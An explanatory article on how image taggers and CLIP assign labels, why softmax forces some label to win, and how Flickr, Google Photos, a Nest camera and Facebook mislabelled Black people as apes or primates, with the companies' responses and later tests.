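# Image classifiers that label people as animals: Flickr, Google Photos, Facebook and CLIP

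## How does software label a photo?

An image tagger is software that attaches words, called tags or labels, to a picture to describe what is in it. Photo apps use taggers so that people can search their photos without captioning them, and some services use them to describe pictures for blind readers. The tags are sometimes wrong, and a few of the mistakes have become notorious. In 2015 Google Photos labelled two Black friends "gorillas", and in 2021 OpenAI measured similar errors in CLIP, its model that scores how well any text matches any picture.

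Tagging differs from object recognition, which finds every object in a scene, as a self-driving car needs to do to avoid obstacles. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that a tagger picks out what is salient, and that people usually read the tags. They say tags express "what—and who—is important and how they deserve to be described". A wrong tag on a person can therefore spoil a search and also imply that the person deserves that description.

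### One photo and a fixed list of words

*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) explains how Google's image search team built the tagger behind Google's photo search. The stand-alone Google Photos app came out two years later and may have used a different model, but the 2013 design was typical of its time and is simple enough to explain by following one photo through it, such as a picture of a dog on a beach.

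Before a classifier can label photos, engineers draw up a label set, the list of words it can choose from. Google's team began with about 2,000 classes, which they took from the most popular labels on Google+ Photos and limited to things a person could recognise by sight. Each class stood for a concept with its own identity number, which kept "jaguar" the animal separate from "Jaguar" the car. If the list has no "alpaca", a photo of an alpaca will get some other label or none.

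To train the software, the team collected 5,000 example pictures for each class, five times as many as in the ImageNet competition, the standard contest in the field. They fed these to a convolutional neural network, a program that passes a picture through many layers of small filters whose settings are adjustable numbers. Whenever the network gives a training picture the wrong scores, the training procedure adjusts the filter settings so that the correct label will score a little higher next time and the others a little lower. Google's examples came from the web, where a picture of a flower tends to be a tidy close-up of one flower, while personal photos are messier. Rosenberg reported that the network handled the difference well, which the team had not taken for granted.

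The trained network reduces the pixels in the photo of the dog on the beach to a long list of numbers, the picture's features. A final layer then computes a raw score for each label as a weighted sum of those features. Rosenberg described this layer as effectively linear, meaning that for each class it divides a space of many dimensions with one flat plane, with the dogs (ideally) on one side and everything else on the other. The photo might score 9 for "dog", 7 for "beach", 4 for "wolf" and −3 for "car". "Person" would be just another label, and confusing a person with an animal would count as no worse an error than confusing a wolf with a dog, unless somebody had set up the system to treat the two errors differently.

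The software shows a label only if its score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 5, our photo gets "dog" and "beach". Raising it to 8 removes "beach", and lowering it to 3 adds "wolf". No setting is simply correct, because a low threshold lets in false labels and a high one removes true ones.

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, showed how much the choice of threshold can matter. They ran OpenAI's model on pictures of members of the US Congress with a list of 300 occupations, and looked at every label that scored above the threshold. At 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The model was the same both times, and the higher threshold had only hidden these associations.

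To keep bad tags from users, Google also cut the list before launch from 2,000 classes to the 1,100 that the network got right most reliably. Software uses the remaining tags for search and can also use them to create albums automatically. Google Photos, for example, groups pictures with similar content, "say lakes or lattes" in the words of Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). Mistakes are more conspicuous in an album, because users see the wrong word as a heading above their own pictures without having searched for it.

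### CLIP and the words a user types

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has no label set of its own and consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be thought of as an arrow pointing in some direction. A text encoder turns text into a vector with the same number of entries.

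OpenAI trained the two encoders together, without choosing categories in advance, on pictures paired with text, such as a photo of a puppy with the words "Pepper the aussie pup". For each batch of pairs, the training procedure scores every picture against every text. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the original pairs and lower the others.

The user chooses the categories after the model has been trained. To sort pictures into dogs and cats, the user types those words, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and the software checks which phrase is closest to each picture. Sorting pictures into categories the user names, without training the model on those categories, is called zero-shot classification.

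"Closest" here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The software multiplies each similarity by about 100 and passes the results through softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into shares that add up to one. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) gives the whole rule in one line, which in simpler symbols reads:

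$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + e^{s_2/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_n/\tau}}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share that label number *i* receives, *sᵢ* is the cosine similarity between that label and the picture, and the sum in the denominator runs over all *n* labels. The exponential of a number is *e* (about 2.718) raised to that power. The temperature, τ (tau), is a constant learned in training. Dividing by a τ of 0.01 is the same as multiplying by 100.

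The public code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* has a worked example in which the picture is a diagram and the labels are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The labels get shares of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. These shares imply that the cosine similarity for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than the one for "a dog". The formula multiplies the similarities by 100 and takes the exponential, which turns that small gap into a ratio of roughly 236 to 1 and makes the result look nearly certain.

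### Why some label always wins

Suppose the user in that example had forgotten to type "a diagram". The similarities for the other two labels would not change, but softmax would divide the full 100% between them, giving "a dog" 58% and "a cat" 42% even though the picture contains neither animal.

Two features of the formula produce this. The exponential of any number is positive, so every label gets some share, and the shares must add up to one whatever the picture shows. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. If two labels have similarities of 0.32 and 0.30, they get 88% and 12%. They get the same shares if their similarities are 0.12 and 0.10 because neither has much to do with the picture. A label with a high share fits better than the other labels, but it can still fit badly. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that any developer can define a class, "and the model will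 provide some result".

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested what happens when the correct label is missing. They ran 50,000 ImageNet pictures from 1,000 classes through CLIP and five similar models. With all 1,000 labels available, CLIP labelled 31,023 pictures correctly, or 62%. They then removed each picture's correct label and ran the models again. All six still assigned a label to every picture, so each gave 50,000 wrong answers.

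Rejecting answers that scored below a threshold helped only a little, although a model should score lower when no label fits. With a threshold on the softmax share loose enough to keep 95% of CLIP's correct answers, more than half of the answers that passed were wrong ones from the second run. When Miller and colleagues made the threshold strict enough that 95% of the remaining answers were correct, it kept only 3.4% of the correct answers. A threshold on the raw cosine similarity, which does not depend on the rival labels, did worse and kept only 0.1% at the same strictness. Adding more words to the list did not help either, as the models made more mistakes when it grew.

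None of this is unique to CLIP. An older tagger that ends in softmax also divides its shares among a fixed list of labels, and it can return no label only because of the threshold. The larger change is that CLIP's users write the list. Google's team could inspect 1,100 classes before launch and remove any that looked dangerous, but a CLIP user can add "criminal" or "gorilla" to the possible labels for a face at any time.

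Newer systems include chatbot-style models that accept pictures and answer in sentences. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that they sometimes reply with a word that is not among the options in the prompt. When the researchers matched such replies to the nearest permitted label, LLaVA-OV's accuracy rose from 43% to 53%, while InternVL3.5's hardly changed. These models can avoid CLIP's forced choice between listed labels, but they can still pick a bad word of their own.

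### Wrong, missing and hidden labels

A wrong label is a word the software shows that doesn't fit the photo, such as "dog" on one of Rosenberg's photos of a donkey.

A label is missing when it fits the photo but the software doesn't produce it, either because its score fell below the threshold or because nobody put the word on the list. Katzman and colleagues give an example of each: a system that does not apply "person" to people wearing hijabs, and one that has tags for Christian objects but no "menorah". They class both as erasure, a failure to recognise that a group or its culture exists.

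A label is hidden when the model recognises the thing but the product suppresses the word. Google told Wired that it had blocked "gorilla" from searches and image tags in Google Photos after the 2015 incident. In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), reporters also tried Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture. Lens could suggest a dog's breed, but for a gorilla it offered no name, only "visual matches", which were photos of other gorillas. This doesn't quite prove that Lens had a hidden "gorilla" label, because finding similar pictures is a separate operation from naming them, but it is hard to see how software that could not distinguish gorillas from other animals would have found the right photos.

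A user who searches for "gorilla" and gets no results cannot tell whether the software hid the label or never assigned it. Hiding a label can also leave an error only partly repaired. If a tagger labels a photo of a woman "gorilla" and fails to label it "person", hiding "gorilla" deals with the wrong label but does not add "person".

### Why "gorilla" is unlike "dog"

Rosenberg called the 2013 tagger's errors "quite reasonable", since a person might also take a goat for a dog. That standard considers only appearance. Tagging a man as a dog is a silly mistake, and perhaps an insulting one, but animal words for people have many meanings, some of them affectionate, and *Kittens, Pigs, Rats, Apes*, by Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer, argues that they are "not invariably dehumanizing". Tagging a Black person as an "ape" or "gorilla" repeats an old racist comparison. In *Types of Mankind* (1854),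 then the leading American text on racial differences, Josiah Nott and George Gliddon printed illustrations comparing Black people to chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, according to Wulf Hund and Charles Mills in The Conversation's *Comparing black people to monkeys has a long dark simian history*. Other religious and scientific theories had placed Africans between Europeans and the apes since the 18th century, and according to The Conversation's *The ape insult*, Europeans used them to justify plantation slavery and colonial rule. The association has outlasted these theories, and the laboratory studies in *Not yet human* (2008) found it among Americans. The offence therefore comes from the combination of tag and photo, and Katzman and colleagues observe that in the Google case neither would have been a problem alone.

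Representational harm is the harm a system does to a group through how it depicts or describes them, rather than through what it gives or denies them, such as a job or a loan. Researchers define its boundaries differently, and Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, argue that the usual definitions are too loose to use for measurement. Dehumanisation happens when people are "depicted, regarded, or treated as not human or less human". This deliberately minimal definition comes from the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, and Bender (2024) takes it as a starting point in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*.

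## What happened at Flickr, Google and Facebook?

Most of the evidence about these errors comes from the people who encountered them and the reporters who followed up. The companies admitted the public errors but explained very little, so it is usually clear what people saw but much less clear what caused it.

### Flickr and the portrait of William

Yahoo owned the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2015. On May 7 of that year, Flickr's product lead announced a redesign in *It's finally easy to upload, access, organize, edit, and share any photo* (Kashyap, 2015). At about the same time, the site began tagging photos automatically to improve search. CNN Money reported that the software tagged a black-and-white photo of Tower Bridge in London with "architecture", "outdoor", "city", "monochrome" and "skyline". The same technology sorted each user's photos into more than 60 categories, and Silicon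 Republic listed animals among them.

Flickr had been generating automatic tags for a couple of years without showing them, according to RBA's *Flickr no longer allows easy deletion of automatic tags*, a blog post by a Flickr user. In May 2015 Flickr made the tags visible and added them to old photos as well as new ones. Users could tell automatic tags from typed ones only by their background colour, which was white for automatic tags and grey for tags typed by a person, according to Griffin (2015) in *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes*.

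Corey Deshon, a photographer, had posted a portrait of William, a Black man he had met. The software added "ape" and "animal" to Deshon's own tags. Commenters noticed, and PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing ‘Racist’ Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled ‘Ape’* quoted one of them: "OMG! APE? Flickr really needs to reconsider auto tagging". Griffin's article came out on May 20, so the tag had been public for 13 days at most. It could have existed for longer, because Flickr had been storing tags nobody could see.

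The software had also tagged a photo of a white woman wearing face paint with "ape" and "animal". CNN Money concluded that the algorithm did not appear to take skin colour into account, but two photos are too few to support that. The woman's photo shows that the tag was not confined to Black people, but not whether they received it more often. If a tagger put "ape" on one in a thousand portraits of Black people and one in a hundred thousand portraits of white people, a site as large as Flickr would soon have examples of both. Comparing the rates would require counts of the portraits of each group and the wrong tags on them, and Flickr gave reporters no such figures. Face paint also changes how a face looks, which might explain the woman's tag but not William's.

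Other mistakes did not involve animals. Flickr's software tagged photos of Nazi concentration camps, including one of a gate at Dachau, with "jungle gym" and "sport". It probably confused the gate with a climbing frame because both are made of bars. Griffin observed that Flickr's errors were usually understandable in this way, such as when a motorbike was tagged as a bicycle. But the Dachau tag is offensive because of what happened there, which a tagger could not learn from the shape of a gate.

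The wrong tags disappeared at different times. When PetaPixel looked at William's portrait, "ape" was gone but "animal" was still there. When CNN Money reported on the tags two weeks after the launch, both were gone from the two portraits, but the concentration camp tags remained. Flickr had fixed those too by December, according to CNN Money's *Flickr labeled photos with racist and offensive tags* (2015).

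Flickr did not tell reporters how many portraits had received animal tags, what pictures it had trained the software on, or whether anyone had checked the tags on people before the launch. A spokesperson said that the process was completely automated and that "no human will ever view your photos to tag them". This was a promise about privacy, but it also meant that users were the most likely to notice a bad tag, and only after it was public.

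### Google Photos and the album called "Gorillas"

Google released its stand-alone Photos app, which made albums automatically, in May 2015, the same month as Flickr's launch. On the evening of Sunday, June 28, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was scrolling through his pictures in the app when he saw that Google had begun to categorise them. The app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation, but it had put a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert under the heading "Gorillas". He told the story three months later in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015).

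Alciné and his friend are Black, and Alciné told WNYC that "of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up". He posted a screenshot on Twitter and wrote that his friend was not a gorilla. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied less than two hours later and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, according to Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*.

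Metz (2021), a New York Times reporter, wrote in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* that the album held more than 80 photos, which Alciné had taken of one friend at a concert in Prospect Park. Metz wrote that Alciné might have let the error go if Google had mistagged only one photo.

### Why 80 errors are different from one

Alciné's reaction makes sense statistically. Suppose a tagger wrongly puts "gorilla" on one in 10,000 photos of people, and each mistake is independent of the others. The chance that it would get 80 particular photos wrong is then 1/10,000 to the 80th power, which is a decimal point followed by 319 zeros and a 1, so nobody would ever see such an album. Since Alciné did see one, the mistakes were not independent, and something the photos had in common must have produced them.

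The photos showed the same woman, presumably in the same clothes and taken with the same camera in the same light. A neural network computes similar features from similar pictures, so if it labelled one of these photos "gorillas", it was likely to label the others the same way. A blurred frame or an odd angle could explain a single wrong tag, but the software made the same mistake eighty times, through every change of pose and expression, and would have kept making it for as long as the friends took similar pictures.

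This also makes the 80 photos weaker evidence of a widespread fault than photos of 80 different people would be. They show that the error was consistent for one person on one occasion, but not how many other people it affected.

Errors that cluster like this are also hard to catch by checking overall accuracy. If the 80 photos were in a test set of a million and all the other tags were right, the tagger would score 99.992%. Someone who checked 1,000 of them at random would have about a 92% chance of seeing none of the 80. Yet the software mislabeled every picture Alciné had taken with his friend, if the caption in WBEZ's *Why Google ‘Thought’ This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* is correct. To find this, a tester would have to work out the error rate separately for each person, or at least for each group of people.

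It is harder to say which shared feature of the photos triggered the label. Alciné tweeted that the app was doing this only with "photos I have with her". He is Black, so dark skin alone did not trigger the label throughout his account. But the affected photos seem to have come from one concert, so either her appearance or the conditions that day could have played a part. Running the same model on photos of her taken elsewhere would have separated the two. Zunger had asked for access to the account, but the press reports mention no such comparison.

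### Where the reports disagree

The Google case is the most widely retold of the four, and accounts of it differ on almost every detail. Alciné's own statements resolve some of these differences.

Sources disagree on the date. *Incident 16*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has June 29, 2015 in one field and June 3, which looks like a mistake, in another. *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* (Alcine, 2025), by Alciné, who now spells his name without the accent, gives the date he posted the picture as "the last day of June". His 2015 interview is the better guide, because it dates from three months after the event and ties it to a television broadcast. It points to the evening of Sunday, June 28, which also fits the tweets, dated June 29 in press reports. Coordinated universal time is four hours ahead of New York in summer,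 so a website that used it would put June 29 on anything Alciné posted after eight that evening.

WNYC reported that Google had resolved the problem within 14 hours, while NextShark's *Google’s Photo Recognition Software Thinks Two Black People are ‘Gorillas’* gave the figure as 15 hours. The outlets may have counted different moments as the end. After Zunger's first reply, Alciné tweeted that two photos were still showing up in searches for "gorilla" and "gorillas", so the label did not disappear from the whole account at once. The order of events is clearer than the total time. According to a CBS News story collected in the AI Incident Database, Zunger first replied after about two hours and promised a fix a couple of hours later.

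Accounts also differ on who was in the pictures. The database's summary describes "a black couple", Metz wrote that the photos were of a friend, and others say they showed Alciné and a friend together. In his 2025 newsletter, Alciné calls the woman in the photos "a friend of mine from high school", so they were not a couple, and his tweet at the time was about photos of the two of them. He adds that the image he posted also showed members of his family, because it was a preview of several of the app's categories.

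The accounts still differ on a few details. In Metz's version, Alciné found the album by clicking on a link to a friend's snapshots, but in WNYC's he was scrolling through his own photos. Alciné's newsletter supports WNYC's version, since it describes the image as coming from his own Google account. Metz dated the concert to nearly a year before the discovery, which would be the summer of 2014, while Christian Today's *Google Photos glitch tags African-Americans as 'gorillas'* gave 2013. Only Metz gives the figure of 80 photos, and he was writing nearly six years after the event. Alciné's tweets can't confirm it, because he had cut the results short to protect his friend's privacy. The figure is consistent with the "series" of photos he described to WNYC, but is best taken as approximate.

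Alcine writes that posting the screenshot meant he had to hide his friend's identity for two years, and that he moved from New York to California. He was also unimpressed by commenters who excused the error because the app was beta software. News reports in 2015 mostly treated the matter as closed once the label was gone, and they included no figure for how many other accounts contained an album like his.

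### A Nest camera that never shipped with the fault

The New York Times reported in 2023 that Google's Nest home-security cameras had mistaken some Black people for animals during internal testing, years after the Photos incident. The cameras used AI to judge whether a person on the property was familiar or a stranger. Google rushed to fix the fault before customers had access to the product.

The account rests on one unnamed person who worked at Google at the time and knew of the incident. The article gives no date for the test and doesn't specify how many people or which animals were involved. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company's goal was to prevent such mistakes "from ever happening", which neither confirms nor denies this one. So the Nest case is the least certain of the four, and the size of the error can't be compared with anything that happened in Photos.

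If the source is right, though, this is the only one of the four cases in which the company found the error before its customers did. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the company had missed the "gorilla" problem in 2015 because too few employees had tried the feature before release. Besides being insulting, a security camera that mistakes a person for an animal fails at its job, because an owner who thinks there is a raccoon on the porch has no reason to look for a visitor or a burglar.

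### Facebook and "videos about Primates"

In early September 2021, a Facebook user who had just finished watching a video saw an automated prompt asking whether to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, had posted the video on June 27, 2020. Scroll.in's *Facebook apologises for feature labelling black men as primates in a video* gave its title as "white man calls cops on black men at marina". It contained no monkeys or apes. According to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*, a white man apparently calls the emergency services on a group of Black men celebrating a birthday, and the video then cuts to an unrelated clip of police officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home.

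The person who saw the prompt sent a screenshot to Darci Groves, a content design manager who had left Facebook that summer. Groves posted it to a feedback forum for current and former employees, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Apologizes After A.I. Puts 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* (2021). A product manager for Facebook Watch, the company's video service, replied that the company was "looking into the root cause". Groves also tweeted the screenshot on a Thursday, writing that her friend had received the prompt the day before. The newspaper had reported the story and Facebook's apology by Friday.

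It is not known how long the mistake lasted, because there is no public evidence of when the prompt first appeared. Groves's friend saw it in September 2021, when the video had been online for 14 months. AI Incident Database's *Incident 113* lists June 27, 2020, the day the Daily Mail uploaded the video, as the date of the incident, although another field on the same page has an estimate of August 2021. The New York Times could not establish whether such messages were widespread.

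Facebook's system was a topic recommender. It linked each video to one or more topics so that it could work out which subjects a person liked and offer more of them. It showed viewers a question rather than a tag, asking whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. The word "keep" implied that the video they had just seen was about primates.

BBC News' *Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'* reports that Facebook called the "Primates" prompt "an algorithmic error" which did not reflect the content of the video. Image-recognition software may have misclassified the men's faces, as headlines about the incident suggest, but Facebook's description would also fit other causes. A recommender can connect a video with a topic through words, such as the video's title or comments, or through viewing habits, if the people who watch one video tend to watch certain others. In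 a system that drew on comments, racist remarks below the video could in principle produce the topic "Primates" without any error in image recognition.

Facebook switched the feature off and promised to investigate the cause, but it did not report what it found in its later public statements. Two months afterwards, NPR Illinois (2021) still described the cause only as a flaw in the company's AI software. In the same month Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, published a long progress report on civil rights (Meta, 2021). The report's section on AI covers fairness guidelines, staff training and product reviews but not the primates prompt.

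The closest thing to an explanation came in January 2023, in a post about Meta's work on fairness. Meta (2023) described how a recommender can create a "harmful association" by pairing pieces of content that are "otherwise harmless as standalone topics". The company wrote that connecting even a benign topic with a group of people can be degrading. It said such associations can arise "through a variety of routes" and can reflect bigotry in the underlying data. In 2022 it had set up a team to study them, and the team had reviewed the company's catalogue of interest topics.

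This fits the 2021 case closely, because "primates" is a harmless topic for a nature video but a racist one under a video of Black men. However, Meta did not name the case, and the post doesn't explain how the Daily Mail's video came to be linked with the word. It is also uncertain whether the prompt was the reason for setting up the team. In March 2023, Meta's vice president for civil rights described the team's task in *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) as understanding "what can cause potentially problematic associations". He reported that Meta had already put some safeguards in place but gave no cause for the 2021 error.

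These four cases are probably a small part of the total. The public ones became news because someone posted a screenshot or complained where reporters could see it, and Groves also knew people inside the company. Journalists have no way to find an error if the user just deletes the tag or dismisses the prompt. The Nest error became public only because someone who had worked at Google talked about it years later.

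| System | Output | How it came to light | What is known of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr automatic tags, May 2015 | "Ape" and "animal" on portraits of a Black man and of a white woman in face paint; "jungle gym" and "sport" on concentration camp photos | Users saw the tags and complained | Flickr gave no specific cause |
| Google Photos, June 2015 | An album called "Gorillas" with some 80 photos of a Black woman at a concert | Alciné found it in his account and tweeted a screenshot | Two former employees told The New York Times that the training data had too few photos of Black people |
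| Google Nest camera, between 2015 and 2023 | Some Black people mistaken for animals | Internal testing, according to one unnamed source | Nothing public |
| Facebook topic recommender, September 2021 | A prompt to "keep seeing videos about Primates" under a video of Black men | A user sent a screenshot to Groves, who posted it | "An algorithmic error"; Meta later described how such associations arise, without naming this case |

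## How did the companies respond?

Google and Facebook apologised soon after their errors became public. Google, Facebook and Flickr all removed the offending words from the pictures people had complained about. To prevent further complaints, Google and apparently Flickr stopped using certain labels, while Facebook switched off a whole feature. Google also promised to improve its recognition software, which is much harder for outsiders to check than whether a word has been removed.

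### Facebook turns off the prompt

Facebook removed the most. It disabled the whole feature that asked viewers whether they wanted more videos on a subject, rather than just removing "Primates" from the topics. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, told The New York Times that Facebook knew its AI was not perfect, and apologised "to anyone who may have seen these offensive recommendations". Her apology left open how many people had seen them, and Facebook may not have known.

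If a company turns off a feature instead of banning a word, it doesn't have to guess which word will cause offence next. Facebook could also do without the feature, because it could still recommend videos without asking people about them. Google could hardly remove search from Photos, because search was one of the app's main attractions.

But the shutdown may not have fixed the underlying error. Facebook's software had linked a video of Black men with primates, and the prompt only made that link visible. If the link remained, the recommender could have kept offering monkey videos to people who had watched the Daily Mail's clip, without their knowing why. Groves, who had posted the screenshot, found the apology inadequate. "Facebook can't keep making these mistakes and then saying, 'I'm sorry,'" she told the newspaper.

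### What Google promised in 2015

Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Zunger, who had answered Alciné on Twitter, said the company would start by removing nearly everything to do with gorillas from Photos, including the label and the ability to search for it. Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015), a copy of a news report from that week, describes this removal as temporary.

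Zunger also promised longer-term work on language, concerning "words to be careful about in photos of people", and on image recognition, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. An article collected in the AI Incident Database reports that he tweeted there was "lots still to be done". He also pointed out that Google had previously had trouble with software tagging people of all races as dogs, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which notes that the company set no date for the longer-term fixes.

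Being careful about words in photos of people is a narrower measure than removing a label, because the app could still tag a gorilla at the zoo and would withhold the word only when there might be a person in the picture. Anyone can check whether Google did this by uploading a photo of a gorilla and searching for it. The promise about dark-skinned faces is harder to check. A tester would have to count the wrong labels on a large number of portraits, and once Google had hidden the label, only Google could do that.

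### Wired's 40,000 animal pictures

In January 2018, two and a half years after Zunger's promises, Wired published a test of Google Photos. The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) reported that the magazine ran more than 40,000 pictures of animals through the app and searched for the animals by name. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons, gibbons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey".

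Those results would make sense if Google had blocked particular words rather than kinds of animal, since a baboon is a monkey and an orangutan is a great ape, like a gorilla. Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier* also reports that Wired could find some kinds of monkey by name if it left out the word "monkey". The software evidently recognised those animals but didn't show them when the search included that word.

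Google confirmed the block. DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it* reports that the company censored "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three words more recently, but The Guardian presents all the removals as a direct result of the 2015 incident. A Google spokesperson told Wired that image labelling was "still early and unfortunately it's nowhere near perfect".

Wired also searched for "black man", "black woman" and "black person", and the app returned black-and-white photos, sorted by gender but not by skin colour. Searches for "Afro" and "African" returned pictures of Black people. Trusted Reviews took these results as a sign that the recognition software was struggling. They could equally be due to Google's caution about words, because a company that doesn't want its software to label people by race would leave "black" to mean a style of photography.

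The block also applied to Google Lens, but Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, the image-recognition service that Google sells to other businesses, identified gorillas correctly. Google therefore had software that could recognise gorillas and chose where to make it available, but it did not explain why its products differed. One possible reason is that Cloud Vision's business customers see the labels first and can decide how to use them, whereas Photos applies labels directly to people's family pictures.

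Flickr seems to have made a similar choice to Google's. According to The Guardian, it had apparently removed "ape" from its tagging vocabulary altogether.

### The New York Times' 44 images

In May 2023, The New York Times repeated the exercise on a much smaller scale but with four companies' products. Its reporters searched a collection of 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects in Google Photos, Apple Photos, Amazon Photos and Microsoft OneDrive. Google's app found cats, kangaroos and most other animals. It found no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and this time no baboons or orangutans either, although the collection contained all of them.

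| Product and test | Primates | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, Wired, 2018 | Nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey"; found baboons, gibbons and orangutans | Found pandas and poodles |
| Google Photos, The New York Times, 2023 | No gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans; found lemurs | Found most |
| Apple Photos, same test | Missed most primates; found lemurs | Found the animals searched for |
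| Amazon Photos, same test | A search for gorillas returned many kinds of primate | Returned too many kinds of animal |
| Microsoft OneDrive, same test | Found none | Found none |

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the failed searches, even though a set of only 44 images can't have included many of each animal. If there was one photo for each of the five searches and the software normally found nine photos in ten, the chance of missing all five would be one in 100,000, assuming the misses were independent. The real chance would be somewhat higher, because the same weakness could affect several kinds of ape. Michael Marconi, a Google spokesman, told the newspaper that the company had prevented its app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

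In 2018 the block covered a few words and let several species through. By 2023 it covered the whole category of monkeys and apes. Google Photos could still find lemurs, which are primates but belong to neither group. Lemurs also look much less like people, and "lemur" is not an old racist insult.

Apple's app behaved much like Google's, but Apple declined to comment, so the evidence that it had blocked anything is circumstantial. When the newspaper searched Apple Photos for "gorilla", the app returned pictures containing the printed word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple had evidently not banned the search term, but the app had no matching label on pictures of the animals.

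Two users had noticed the gap nearly four years earlier. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019), a blog post by an iPhone owner with gorilla photos in his collection, reports that a search for "gorilla" found nothing and suggested "Mammal" or "Elephant" instead. *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), posted on Apple's support forum that October, reports that monkeys appeared in a search for "animals" but not in one for "monkey". The software had identified the monkeys as animals and could link "gorilla" to mammals, so a hidden label seems more likely than an oversight. It is unknown whether Apple had found an error of its own or was learning from Google's.

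OneDrive failed to find any animal the reporters searched for, which suggests that its search was weak rather than that Microsoft had blocked primates. Amazon Photos did return gorillas, but mixed them with other primates, and its results for other animals were just as imprecise. Amazon accepted a risk of mislabeling people that Google and Apple avoided, but the 44 test images included too few people to estimate that risk.

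### The argument for blocking

Marconi said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, joined the company after the gorilla incident and worked with the Photos team, but had left by the time she spoke to The New York Times. She also supported removing the label, "at least for a while", and asked people to weigh how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype.

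Being unable to search for gorillas is much less harmful than having a person labelled as one. Someone who can't find a gorilla by name can scroll to the day of the zoo visit, while Alciné had to see his friend labelled a gorilla. Mitchell added that "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications," and that because Google has billions of users, even a glitch affecting one in a billion will happen to somebody.

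This is a strong argument for blocking the label in 2015, when Google knew its software made the error and had no better remedy ready. It is also an argument for acting quickly. A company can remove a label much faster than it can collect new pictures and train a new model, and in the meantime the removal protects people who have never heard of the problem.

Google called the removal temporary in 2015, and Techdirt understood that the terms would stay blocked until the company had solved the problem. But if even one mistake in a billion is too many, no improvement in the software will be enough to end the block. By 2023, the block had lasted eight years and covered more animals than when it began. Neither Google nor Mitchell named an error rate at which the label could return.

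The argument also depends on few people needing the word. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" to find pictures of his wife's late dog. The results included a portrait of his Ghanaian grandmother. Apple can leave gorillas out of photo search with few complaints, but a photo app that could not find dogs would be a poor product.

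Damien's portrait was a black-and-white picture of Anna with her eyes closed, a scarf round her head and her hand against her face. He had edited it to bring out her dark skin against a white shirt, and he suspected that the editing had caused the mistake. The pose may also have caused it, and the app labeled the other pictures of her in his library correctly. One photo isn't enough to tell whether this happens more often to Black people, but it does show that blocking the labels for apes and monkeys doesn't stop software from labeling people as other animals. Damien could find no way to report the mistake to Apple, and he could only get the portrait out of his searches for "dog" by deleting it from his library.

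### What outsiders can't see

Alciné was dismayed in 2023 that Google had still not fully solved the problem. "I'm going to forever have no faith in this A.I.," he told The New York Times. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked how people could trust the software in other situations. Companies use similar technology to steer cars and identify suspects, and removing a label would not make errors harmless in those uses.

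Their complaint is partly that the block, which protects users from the error, also prevents anyone outside Google from measuring it. If a tester uploaded 10,000 portraits of Black people to Google Photos and searched for "gorilla", the app would return nothing whether the underlying model had mislabeled none of them or a thousand. Wired and The New York Times could therefore tell that the words were missing, but not whether the software had improved.

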